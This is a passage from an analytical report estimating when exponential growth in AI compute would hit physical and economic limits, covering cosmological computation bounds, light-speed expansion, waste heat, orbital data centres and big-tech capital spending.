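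If growth were slower, reaching the limit would take centuries or millennia. AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If spending on chips stopped rising, installed compute could eventually grow no faster than this, and would take about 520 years to reach the limit. If the compute used in the largest training run grew by 3 per cent a year, roughly the growth rate of the world economy, it would reach the limit in about 7,300 years (own calculations).

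The choice of unit makes little difference by comparison. Counting each FLOP as a thousand elementary operations brings the date forward by 4.3 years if compute grows fivefold a year and by 7.5 years if it grows 2.5-fold. Counting only erased bits, at Forethought's figure of about ten per FLOP, brings it forward by 1.4 years at fivefold growth (own calculations).

Using effective compute in the formula would be a more serious mistake. Effective compute grows tenfold a year, so the formula would give a wait of only 93 years, but much of that growth comes from better algorithms, which do not bring a physical limit any closer.

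### The 600-year limit on Moore's law

Krauss and Starkman concluded in 2004 that Moore's law could not continue for more than 600 years. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, and later versions of the law use a doubling time of 18 months to two years. Physics World's *Accelerating universe will limit technology* reported that people in the semiconductor industry expected the law to break down within a decade or two.

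The paper doesn't give a starting point or the calculation behind the 600 years, but the starting point appears to be one bit. The paper's limit of 1.35 × 10^120 is about 2^399, so a civilisation that began with one bit would reach it after 399 doublings, or 599 years at 18 months per doubling (own calculation). Starting from one bit also fits the paper's claim that the limit applies to "any technological civilization".

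By 2004, however, computers were far beyond a single bit. Lloyd had estimated that all the world's computers performed at most 10^31 operations in the two years to about 2001. He assumed a billion computers, each running at a billion cycles per second and performing 100,000 elementary operations per cycle. Reaching the limit from 10^31 takes only 296 doublings. At 18 months each, they would take 444 years and end around 2445 (own calculation).

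With a doubling time of two years, the same 296 doublings take 592 years, which also rounds to 600. Krauss and Starkman cite Lloyd's paper, so they may have started from a figure like his and used the slower version of Moore's law. Starting from a single bit fits slightly better, but the arithmetic can't show which starting point they used.

Today's largest training run is about 310 doublings below the limit, slightly further than Lloyd's total for all computers in 2001. Reaching the limit would take much less time now only because the doubling time has fallen from 18 months to 5.2 months.

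### Lloyd's 250 years

Lloyd's estimate of 250 years is for reaching the speed of his one-kilogram "ultimate laptop", not the universe's limit. That speed is forty orders of magnitude beyond the laptops of 2000. Closing the gap would take 133 doublings, which is 199 years if each doubling takes 18 months, or 266 years if each takes two years (own calculation).

Lloyd's 250 years is between the two and would end around 2250. On present trends, installed AI compute would also reach Krauss and Starkman's limit around then. This is a coincidence, because Lloyd's target is the maximum speed of a computer made from one kilogram of matter, while Krauss and Starkman's limit is the total computation possible with everything a civilisation could gather.

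Lloyd's date is also more sensitive to how one counts operations, because computing speed doubles much more slowly under Moore's law than the compute used in AI training runs. In his 2002 estimate for the world's computers, he assumed that each machine performs 10^14 operations per second, ten thousand times the 10^10 in his laptop paper. Starting from the higher figure would make the date about 27 years earlier at one doubling every two years (own calculation). At the present growth rate of AI training runs, the same factor would change the date by less than six years.

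## Could growth stay exponential beyond the Solar System?

The speed of light limits how quickly anyone can reach new matter and energy. Exponential growth would soon require more of both than could be reached in time, and at the present growth rate of AI training runs, this would happen before expansion reached the nearest star. Extrapolated growth would hit the universe's limit on computation in 134 years, but reaching all the matter counted in that limit would take about ten billion years.

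### Where exponential growth has to stop

Suppose a civilisation spreads out from the Sun and uses everything inside a sphere of radius R. If resources are equally dense everywhere, the amount it controls is proportional to R³. A 1 per cent increase in radius adds about 3 per cent to the volume, so resources grow at three times the rate of the radius. The edge cannot move faster than light, which means:

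yearly growth rate of resources ≤ 3c/R

This maximum falls as the sphere expands, from 3 per cent a year at a radius of 100 light years to 0.3 per cent at 1,000. Growth at a constant rate r must therefore end by the time the radius reaches 3c/r, or 3/r in light years, where r is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For slow growth, r is almost the same as the yearly percentage growth.

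In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner made a calculation of this kind for a population growing by 2 per cent a year and found a maximum radius of about 50 parsecs, or 160 light years. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) repeats it with growth rates of about 1 per cent and gets 70 to 100 parsecs. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) describes a 2002 version by McInnes, who named the sphere the "light cage". *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) derives the same bound for energy.

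The last column of the table assumes, as McInnes does, that growth starts from a sphere the size of the Earth. The first row gives his result, and the other rows are this report's own calculations.

| What grows | r per year | Radius at which growth must slow | Time to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| McInnes's population, 1% a year | 0.01 | 300 light years | 8,000 years |
| World economy, about 3% a year | 0.03 | 100 light years | 2,600 years |
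| AI's electricity use, 15% a year | 0.15 | 20 light years | 480 years |
| Installed AI compute, 2.5x a year | 0.92 | 3.3 light years | 73 years |
| Largest training run, 5x a year | 1.61 | 1.9 light years | 40 years |

The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light years away, so neither measure of AI compute could keep growing at its present rate all the way there. The table's figures are also optimistic, because they assume that empty space is as useful as the Earth.

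Real ships would be slower than light, and the radius of McInnes's light cage shrinks in proportion to their speed. Wiley thinks 5 per cent of light speed is more realistic for a civilisation that has to stop and build new ships along the way. At that speed, the radius shrinks from 300 light years to 15. The time to reach it falls only from 8,000 years to 7,000, because the early doublings take up most of that time. For compute growing fivefold a year, the radius would be only 0.09 light years (own calculation).

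Building ships faster would do little to speed up expansion between galaxies, because the travel takes much longer than anything else, including building new ones. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) therefore models a civilisation as a sphere that expands at a fixed fraction of light speed.

### Could better hardware make up the difference?

The bound applies to matter and energy, and it limits compute only once hardware can no longer get more computation from the same amount of them. Until then, compute can grow without expanding into new territory. At room temperature, machines that erase bits can still improve by a factor of about a million, which growth of fivefold a year would use up in less than nine years (own calculation).

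After that, the distance to the nearest star becomes a problem. The journey takes 4.2 years even at light speed, and in that time compute would have to rise about 860-fold using only the Solar System's resources. Proxima Centauri and its two companion stars have about twice the mass of the Sun, so reaching them would only triple the civilisation's resources (own calculations).

Reversible machines could exceed the limit on erasure, but they would still fall far short of 10^120 operations by the extrapolated date. In 134 years, light from Earth will have passed about 40,000 stars. If each were as heavy as the Sun, and a civilisation could convert all of them into energy today and compute at the full Margolus-Levitin rate for 134 years, it would perform about 2 × 10^95 operations, nearly 25 orders of magnitude too few (own calculation). Only an exotic design like Jordan's, which is not subject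 to the Margolus-Levitin limit, could perform more operations with the same energy.

### Cubic growth

Once the edge of the expanding sphere moves at light speed, its radius increases by one light year per year, so its volume grows as the cube of time. Ord describes growth beyond the Solar System as "slow and cubic". Each doubling of the volume takes 26 per cent as long as the expansion has already lasted. After a century the next doubling takes 26 years, and after a million years it takes 260,000 years (own calculation). By comparison, training compute currently doubles every 5.2 months.

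Wiley gives the density of stars near the Sun as 0.004 per cubic light year. A civilisation expanding at light speed for a century would therefore reach about 17,000 stars, while fivefold annual growth over the same period would multiply its compute by about 10^70 (own calculations). Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that the galaxy contains about 10^70 atoms. Something that started as one atom and grew by that factor would need the whole galaxy.

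Growth slows again when the sphere becomes as large as the galaxy's disc is thick, about 1,000 light years. Beyond that, the top and bottom of the sphere expand into nearly empty space, and the civilisation finds new stars only around the rim. The number of stars it reaches then grows as the square of the radius instead of the cube, which lowers the maximum growth rate at 1,000 light years from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent a year (own calculation).

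At the edge of the galaxy's disc, growth almost stops until the ships reach another large galaxy. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) points out that nobody could use up the galaxy in less than about 100,000 years, because its disc is about 100,000 light years across, or the Virgo cluster of galaxies in less than 60 million years. Exponential growth would require these resources much sooner. Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate that energy use growing by 2.6 per cent a year would go from the output of the Sun to that of a whole galaxy in about 900 years, a result they mark as "not physically reasonable". If energy use grew fivefold each year, it would go from the output of one star to that of the galaxy's 200 billion stars in 16 years (own calculation).

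McInnes thought that reaching the light cage could destroy a civilisation. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), he argued that either society collapses or its members agree to limit their growth. Wiley doubts that a collapse would spread, because ships could carry too few people between stars for one crowded system to overwhelm its neighbours. McInnes conceded that a civilisation could fill the galaxy in a few million years by growing at its frontier while keeping its population steady in the interior.

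The danger is also specific to populations, which can outgrow their resources. Chips can't be made without materials, so if AI compute reached the bound, it would probably just grow more slowly.

### The earliest possible date

The farthest matter that Krauss and Starkman count towards their limit is about 7 billion light years away on today's map. Even at light speed, machines would take longer than 7 billion years to get there, because space expands while they travel. In the pair's model, a machine reaches matter at a fraction x of the horizon distance after this time:

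arrival time = −(1/H) × ln(1 − x)

H is the expansion rate, and 1/H is about 14 billion years. For the farthest matter, x is 1/2, so the journey takes 14 billion × ln 2, or about 9.7 billion years. By then, distances between galaxies will have doubled.

Bringing the energy home takes longer, because the return beam must cross space that is still expanding. The formula for the return is the same, with 2x in place of x. The time grows without limit as x approaches 1/2, so the last of the energy never arrives.

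| Stage | Time from now |
|---|---|
| Machines reach the farthest matter | 9.7 billion years |
| Half the collectable energy is home | 15 billion years |
| Nine-tenths is home | 29 billion years |
| 99 per cent is home | 46 billion years |

These figures are this report's own calculations from Krauss and Starkman's equations, with the amount of matter in each expanding region held constant. They assume every machine travels at light speed and starts work on arrival, so they are the earliest dates the model allows. Using the energy to perform 10^120 erasures would also require waiting about a trillion years for space to cool.

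The total energy collected is about 2 × 10^20 times what the Sun's entire mass would yield. An increase of that size takes 29 years at fivefold growth per year. Spread over 9.7 billion years, it averages about five parts in a billion per year (own calculations).

### Travelling faster than light

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has proposed a much earlier date. *Intelligence could saturate the universe, says Kurzweil*, a 2002 news item from his site, KurzweilAI, reports his claim that intelligence could fill the universe within 300 years if "we could overcome the speed-of-light limitation". By then, he said, computing capacity would have grown by a factor of 10^90, or one doubling a year (own calculation). In a conversation that Terasem Journals published, he told the physicist Frank Tipler that the process might take "a small number of centuries" without the speed-of-light limit and billions of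 years with it. The second figure agrees with the dates above.

Ray Kurzweil has suggested two ways around the speed-of-light limit. In Edge's *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?* (2005), he wrote that if the speed of light has ever changed, engineers might learn to change it much more. Otherwise, they might use wormholes, which are hypothetical shortcuts through space. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he calls the existence of a way around the limit his own "speculation" and argues that an advanced intelligence would find one if it exists. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

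Even ships much faster than light would not keep growth exponential for long. Mullan and Haqq-Misra show that changing the maximum speed by a factor β changes the final radius by the same factor and moves the date when exponential growth ends by (3/r) × ln β, where r is the growth rate. They apply this to ships slower than light, but the arithmetic also works for faster ones. At a million times the speed of light, fivefold growth could continue for only another 26 years, to a radius of 1.9 million light years, which is not quite as far as the Andromeda galaxy. Reaching Krauss and Starkman's most distant matter before exponential growth ended would require nearly four billion times the speed of light (own calculations, ignoring the expansion of space).

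To keep growth exponential, wormholes would have to open near new matter fast enough to multiply the accessible supply by five each year, eventually reaching billions of galaxies. A single wormhole to a distant galaxy would provide only that galaxy's resources, after which growth would slow again.

### New physics

A discovery might instead allow far more computation from the matter we already have. But a single discovery would raise the limit only once, and exponential growth can continue only if the limit keeps rising. To sustain fivefold growth a year for a century, physicists would have to find a dozen successive millionfold improvements.

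By Hanson's figures, if the world economy doubled only every 15 years, it would still grow by a factor of about 10^200 in ten thousand years. If that economy were spread across the galaxy's 10^70 atoms, each atom would have to support 10^130 times today's entire economy (own calculation). Ordinary scientific progress, in which most discoveries give a limited gain, would not be enough to keep growth exponential. The calculation doesn't rule out new physics, however, and value need not be proportional to matter.

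### Reversible computing

Reversible computing is the only one of these ways around the limit that needs no new laws of physics. It could let compute grow for a time on a fixed supply of energy, but for compute to keep growing fivefold a year, the energy lost per step would have to fall by a factor of five every year.

Reducing the energy lost per step requires much more hardware. In the simplest designs, this loss is proportional to the machine's speed. Cutting it to a fifth means running each machine at a fifth of the speed, so performing five times as many operations at the same power takes 25 times as many machines (own calculation). Matter would then limit growth instead of energy, and its supply grows no faster than the sphere.

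Once error correction uses most of the energy, the error rate must also fall slightly more than fivefold each year.

Krauss and Starkman, replying to Dyson in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, accept that computing with almost no energy loss is "the only remaining hope" for endless thought. They still reject this possibility because a civilisation with finite information can perform only a finite number of different computations. They also argue that a conscious mind has to observe the world and, if its memory is finite, erase old memories, and that both use energy. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) recounts these objections but describes reversible computing as a highly promising way for a civilisation to last forever.

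Their disagreement is about whether computation could continue forever. Exponential growth would be harder, because the rate of computation would have to keep multiplying, and reversible machines save the most energy when they run slowly.

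## How much room is there on Earth and around the Sun?

Computers that used all of the Sun's light and worked close to the Landauer limit could perform about 10^46 FLOP per second. This is nearly 24 orders of magnitude more than all of today's AI chips combined can do. If installed compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach that level in about 59 years. On Earth, waste heat would stop that growth sooner.

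### Forethought's estimates

In Forethought's research note, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill estimated how far effective compute could grow before reaching physical limits. They left out human constraints such as regulation.

| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6, of which 2 with present technology | Efficiency rises from 10^13 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule |
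| Energy on Earth | 5 | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold, and solar power raises total energy use 3,000-fold |
| Energy in space | 9 more | Capturing all sunlight gives a billion times as much again |
| Software | 13 | Training becomes far more efficient than human learning |

The software figure is the least certain. Forethought assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP, and that training a future model it calls GPT-6 would take 10^29. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore save five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds 4 to 12 more for improving on the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is a blind search. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

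This assumes that one FLOP is equally useful in a brain and in the model. The result also depends on the size of the training run. If the largest run so far used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, as the trend implies, the gap to the brain is only 3.6 orders of magnitude and the midpoint falls below 12 (own calculation).

Hardware and software together leave room for 33 orders of magnitude of growth, 20 from installed compute and 13 from software. At present rates, software would improve threefold a year and reach its limit in about 27 years, while installed compute would take 50 years (own calculations). Forethought notes that diminishing returns could slow progress long before either date.

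### Checking the hardware total

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts. At 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, this would power 1.1 × 10^46 FLOP per second. The world's AI chips can perform about 3 × 10^22 operations per second, which leaves room for 23.6 orders of magnitude of growth. Forethought's estimate is 20 orders of magnitude, smaller by a factor of nearly 4,000. The gap is the product of several small differences (own calculations, taking world electricity use as 3.5 terawatts and all energy use as 20 terawatts).

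| Reason for the gap | Factor |
|---|---|
| Forethought rounds 6.5 down to 6 and 5.5 down to 5 | 9 |
| It gives AI 10 to 30 per cent of the supply, not all of it | 5 |
| It measures AI's share against electricity but future growth against all energy | 6 |
| The Sun's output is about six billion times its figure for Earth, not one billion | 6 |
| Today's chips perform less than its power and efficiency figures imply | 2.3 |

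Forethought's total is therefore a cautious estimate of the same limit. The higher estimate is 4,000 times larger, but if installed compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it would reach the higher limit only nine years later, around 2085 instead of 2076 (own calculation).

### How far can present chips improve?

Nearly all processors use a type of transistor circuit called CMOS, which loses energy mainly by switching transistors and charging the wires between them. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the maximum efficiency of CMOS from these two losses.

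The estimate for the transistors starts from the Landauer limit and raises it by one or two orders of magnitude, because storing a bit reliably takes more energy. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers switches at least 30 transistors, or up to 3,000 if the surrounding control circuits are included. These ranges give a ceiling between 3 × 10^14 and 10^18 FLOP per joule.

The energy lost in a wire is proportional to the wire's length, its capacitance per unit of length (how much charge it holds at a given voltage) and the square of the voltage. Capacitance per centimetre barely changed between 2007 and 2022, so most of the possible savings come from shorter wires and lower voltages. Ho and colleagues doubt that practical chips could run below 0.1 volts, compared with about 0.7 volts today. Counting only the energy lost in wires, the maximum efficiency is between 1.5 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP per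 joule.

Combining thousands of random draws from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers. The energy needed for a multiplication grows roughly as the square of the number of bits, so the equivalent for 16-bit numbers is 2.9 × 10^14, which is 207 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100. The uncertainty is a factor of five either way, so the true ratio could easily be 40 or 1,000. If efficiency keeps improving by 40 per cent a year, chips will reach the central estimate by about 2038, 16 years after the H100 came out (own calculation).

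For 8-bit numbers, Forethought's ceiling of 3 × 10^19 is still about 25,000 times the central estimate (own calculation). Closing that gap would require a different kind of hardware. Ho and colleagues excluded reversible, analogue and optical designs, as well as chips that compute inside their memory.

The cost of electricity would also limit how cheap computing could become. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips were free and 207 times more energy-efficient, but electricity cost the same, a dollar would buy about 2,300 times as much computation as in 2023 (own calculation).

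### Five limits on energy use

Nachtrieb and Smith calculated when growing energy use would reach five physical limits. They call moving energy collection into space "the obvious next step". Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit from that move.

The times in the table come from the earlier growth formula, t = k/r, where r is the growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to present use. Present use is the 633 exajoules (6.33 × 10^20 joules) that the world uses in a year, except in the last column, where it is AI's own electricity use (own calculation).

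| Limit | k | Years at 15% growth | Years if growth starts from AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fuel on Earth, including fuel for fusion | 22.0 | 147 | 187 |
| Waste heat raises the Earth's surface to 100°C | 10.0 | 67 | 106 |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 9.1 | 60 | 100 |
| The Sun's full output | 30.6 | 204 | 243 |
| Light speed stops exponential growth | 35.5 | 237 | 276 |

The correction matters because Nachtrieb and Smith apply 15 per cent growth to all energy use, although that is the rate they report for AI's electricity demand. They put AI at 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, or about 1.7 exajoules a year. At 15 per cent growth, AI would take 40 years to reach the 633 exajoules at which their calculation begins. In the paper's simulation, where AI's energy use grows by 15 per cent a year and other uses by 2 per cent, solar panels cover the Earth around 2100,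 whereas under the simple formula energy use reaches the limit on sunlight around 2084.

For the light-speed limit, their text uses a k of about 50, which gives 333 years, but their table has the correct value of 35.5, which gives 237 years. At 15 per cent growth, light speed becomes the limit at a radius of 20 light years. A sphere of that size contains about 130 stars, and growing from the output of one star to that of 130 takes only 33 years (own calculation). McInnes's method gives 480 years for the same radius because it starts from a sphere the size of the Earth.

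Even 1.5 per cent is probably too high a starting point, because it matches Forethought's upper figure for all data centres, and AI uses only 10 to 20 per cent of that. But AI's energy use is probably growing much faster than 15 per cent a year. If installed compute grows 2.5-fold and chips become 40 per cent more efficient each year, the power they need rises about 1.8-fold a year. Starting from roughly 10 gigawatts, AI would release enough heat to boil the oceans in about 30 years (own calculation), though neither this date nor the earlier one is a forecast.

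### Why heat is a tighter limit than fuel

Nearly all the energy a computer uses becomes heat. The Earth can lose extra heat only by radiating it into space, and to radiate more it has to get warmer. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the world's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap 2.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat is a negligible cause of warming today.

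Its effect would grow with energy use. In their model, the rise in the Earth's average temperature is:

warming = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1] kelvin

Here Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre, 238 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs in the same units, and 288 kelvin (15°C) is the Earth's average surface temperature. The table applies the formula to two danger levels that Balbi and Lingam discuss and to the boiling point of water (own calculations). The last two columns assume 15 per cent growth, the first in all energy use and the second in AI's energy use, starting from 1.5 per cent of electricity.

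| Warming | Likely effect | Energy use, compared with today | Years, all energy | Years, AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Collapse of many ecosystems | 500 times | 42 | 81 |
| 42 K | The Earth begins to lose its water to space | 4,300 times | 56 | 95 |
| 85 K | The surface reaches 100°C | 11,000 times | 62 | 101 |

The Earth would become uninhabitable well before it boiled. These dates may also be too late, because the model leaves out further changes in the atmosphere that could add to the warming. Nachtrieb and Smith's calculation puts boiling five years later because it omits the greenhouse effect, so their Earth starts at about −18°C. Slower growth would only postpone the problem. Balbi and Lingam find that at 1 per cent a year, a planet like the Earth becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth.

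Fuel could last far longer if fusion works. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that fusing all the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in the oceans would release 1.6 × 10^13 exajoules, enough for 48 million years if people kept waste heat below the level that would warm the Earth by 6 kelvin. Without fusion, fuel is a tighter limit than heat. If all energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, the Earth's coal, oil, gas and uranium would run out in 34 years, eight years before warming reached 6 kelvin (own calculations).

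Solar power causes less warming than fossil or nuclear fuels, but it still causes some. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, consider it safe because it redirects heat that the Earth already receives, whereas the fuels add new heat. Balbi and Lingam show that solar panels also add heat, because they are usually darker than the ground they cover and absorb light that the Earth would have reflected. In their model, perfectly black panels cause 30 per cent as much warming as a fuel that supplies the same power.

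Forethought's 3,000-fold increase in solar energy would capture about a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. By this formula, it would warm the planet by about 10 kelvin (own calculation). That estimate is probably too high, because clouds reflect most of the sunlight that the Earth sends back to space, and panels on the ground would not remove them. But collecting sunlight in space and beaming the power down would add new heat, as fuel does.

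Zhu and Zhu also argue that AI could offset its heat by making the rest of the economy more efficient, for example by finding better shipping routes. This could help today but would make almost no difference later. At 15 per cent growth, energy use would be 500 times what it is now by the time warming reached 6 kelvin, so even if AI eliminated every other use of energy, it would postpone that warming by less than a week (own calculation).

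### Using all of the Sun's light

Machines in space could release their heat without warming the Earth, but they would need an enormous surface to radiate it. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, a perfect radiator gives off 460 watts per square metre. Radiating the Sun's whole output at that temperature would take a sphere 1.7 times as wide as the Earth's orbit, slightly wider than the orbit of Mars. Colder machines could erase more bits per joule, but halving the temperature would require 16 times the area for only twice the computation (own calculations).

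The next table shows how long installed compute could keep growing 2.5-fold a year within the limits on Earth and around the Sun (own calculations, for 8-bit numbers). The rows for Earth assume that all energy comes from fuel and that warming stops at 6 kelvin.

| Energy | Chips | Maximum FLOP per second | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Best CMOS | 10^31 | 22 |
| Earth | Near the Landauer limit | 3 × 10^35 | 33 |
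| All sunlight | Best CMOS | 4 × 10^41 | 48 |
| All sunlight | Near the Landauer limit | 10^46 | 59 |

Going from the Earth's heat limit to the Sun's full output would multiply the available power by nearly 40 billion but add only about 26 years of growth. Reversible machines could exceed these figures, though they would need more hardware.

### Data centres in orbit

Several companies plan to move some computing into space, where satellites can collect sunlight almost continuously. SpaceX applied to the US communications regulator, the FCC, on 30 January 2026 to launch up to one million satellites as orbital data centres (FCC, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026) reports that 16,910 satellites were in orbit at the time.

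The FCC approved the plan, now called Starmind, on 25 November. Marcia Smith (2026) explains in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* that SpaceX must deploy one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. She also mentions a list of nine companies planning orbital data centres. Szondy (2026) describes satellites 70 to 75 metres in size in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*.

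TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* reports that the approval covers only certain radio links, and that SpaceX must submit more documents on space debris before it uses orbits above 600 kilometres.

According to SpaceX's filing, quoted by Forrester (2026) in *SpaceX wants 1m extra satellites*, launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts of computing power annually. That would run about 140 million H100 chips, more than nine times the world's installed total in early 2026. Space Connect reports a longer-term claim of one terawatt a year, with the Starship rocket carrying 200 tonnes per flight and launching as often as once an hour. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, one terawatt a year would require a launch about every ten minutes (own calculations).

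Cooling computers in space is a major engineering problem. On Earth, air or water carries heat away from a chip, but a vacuum is a good insulator, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. Forrester and Marcia Smith both suggest that the cold of space makes cooling easy, which is misleading. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) calls cooling a hidden bottleneck that often limits how much computing a satellite can do.

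*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary design in which a radiator of 2 by 3 metres, weighing about 5 kilograms, gets rid of 2 kilowatts and keeps the electronics at about 80°C. At that rate, 100 gigawatts would need 300 square kilometres of radiators, which would take up a quarter of the mass that SpaceX allows for its satellites (own calculations). The target is therefore demanding, but cooling alone does not rule it out.

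Radiators also have to draw heat from the right places. In thermal simulations with limited radiator capacity, *Space-CIM* (2026) found that a graphics chip and its separate memory developed hot spots severe enough to force the chip to slow down. Chips that compute inside their memory performed better under the same constraints.

Another design spreads the computing over thousands of panels, each with a solar collector, chips and a radiator. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a 16-megawatt satellite of this kind and says it could cool itself without moving parts. The design is still a concept and relies on best-guess assumptions.

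Companies disagree about when orbital computing will be worth its cost. SpaceX told the FCC that it could become the cheapest option within two to three years. Google, whose own project is called Suncatcher, thinks it could make economic sense by the mid-2030s but lists cooling, communication with the ground and reliability as unsolved problems. Amazon, a rival satellite operator, called SpaceX's project a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). Amazon, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's application. The physicist Peter Plavchan warned that a company could fill the useful orbits with cheap satellites to keep others out.

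In its application, SpaceX calls the project a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level" civilisation, meaning one that uses the whole output of its star. If SpaceX added one terawatt every year, it would take about 380 trillion years to match the Sun's output (own calculation).

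## What is likely to slow AI compute first?

Late deliveries of data-centre capacity already hold back some AI spending, but a shortage of money is the most likely cause of a lasting slowdown, probably before 2030. Electricity, chip production and the length of training runs could slow growth soon afterwards. Any of these would take effect decades before AI reached the limits set by waste heat or the Sun's output.

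### Money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investments in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025. Most of it pays for chips and data centres. The table shows what would happen if this spending kept growing at the same rate, assuming world output stays at $115 trillion a year (own calculation).

| Year | Spending by the four companies | Share of world output |
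|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 2% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 6% |
| 2032 | $22 trillion | 19% |
| 2034 | $70 trillion | 61% |
| 2035 | $124 trillion | 107% |

If the four companies' spending kept growing by 77 per cent a year, it would pass the world's yearly output in about nine years, or about six months later if world output grew by 3 per cent a year. Spending growth would have to slow much sooner, because people need most of what the world produces for other purposes. If the companies could spend at most a tenth of world output, growth of 77 per cent a year would end in about 2031 (own calculation).

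In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending at five large cloud companies was growing about 70 per cent a year, while the cash from their operations was growing about 23 per cent. On those trends, spending would overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026.

That forecast seems to have been right. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a news article based on Financial Times reporting, says that Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more in that quarter than their operations brought in. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, so the four companies together were about $27 billion short (own calculation).

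Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the four lost $900 billion in market value after publishing these results. Investors were also worried about slowing growth in Google's search business, so AI spending was not the only reason for the fall. Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year, which suggests that some of the investment is paying off.

The companies now have to borrow or sell shares to keep expanding. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that five of them issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that large cloud companies could spend $1.16 trillion in 2027. That would be about 60 per cent more than the four companies plan to spend in 2026 (own calculation), though the rise would be smaller if the bank's estimate covers more than those four.

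Lenders still seem willing to finance much of this. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the project. Most of the money goes to separate companies that buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promises to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of this protected debt pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the unprotected part, which is also repaid last, pays 8.5 per cent.

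Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The example supports this for the next year or two, but it also shows how much the lending depends on guarantees from suppliers. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom's sales would drop at the same time as it had to honour its guarantee.

For now, buyers seem to want more compute than suppliers can deliver. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. Microsoft also cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, which *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) attributes to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. The Information, however, describes capital, not compute, as the primary bottleneck, and quotes an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion.

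Money will matter more once the leading developers can no longer expand by taking a larger share of the existing supply of compute. Anthropic and OpenAI used about 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an example in which they start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five.

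After that, the two companies could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry more than doubled its spending each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by then. The study examined four constraints but did not try to predict whether developers would pay for such a run.

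| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text or other data) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
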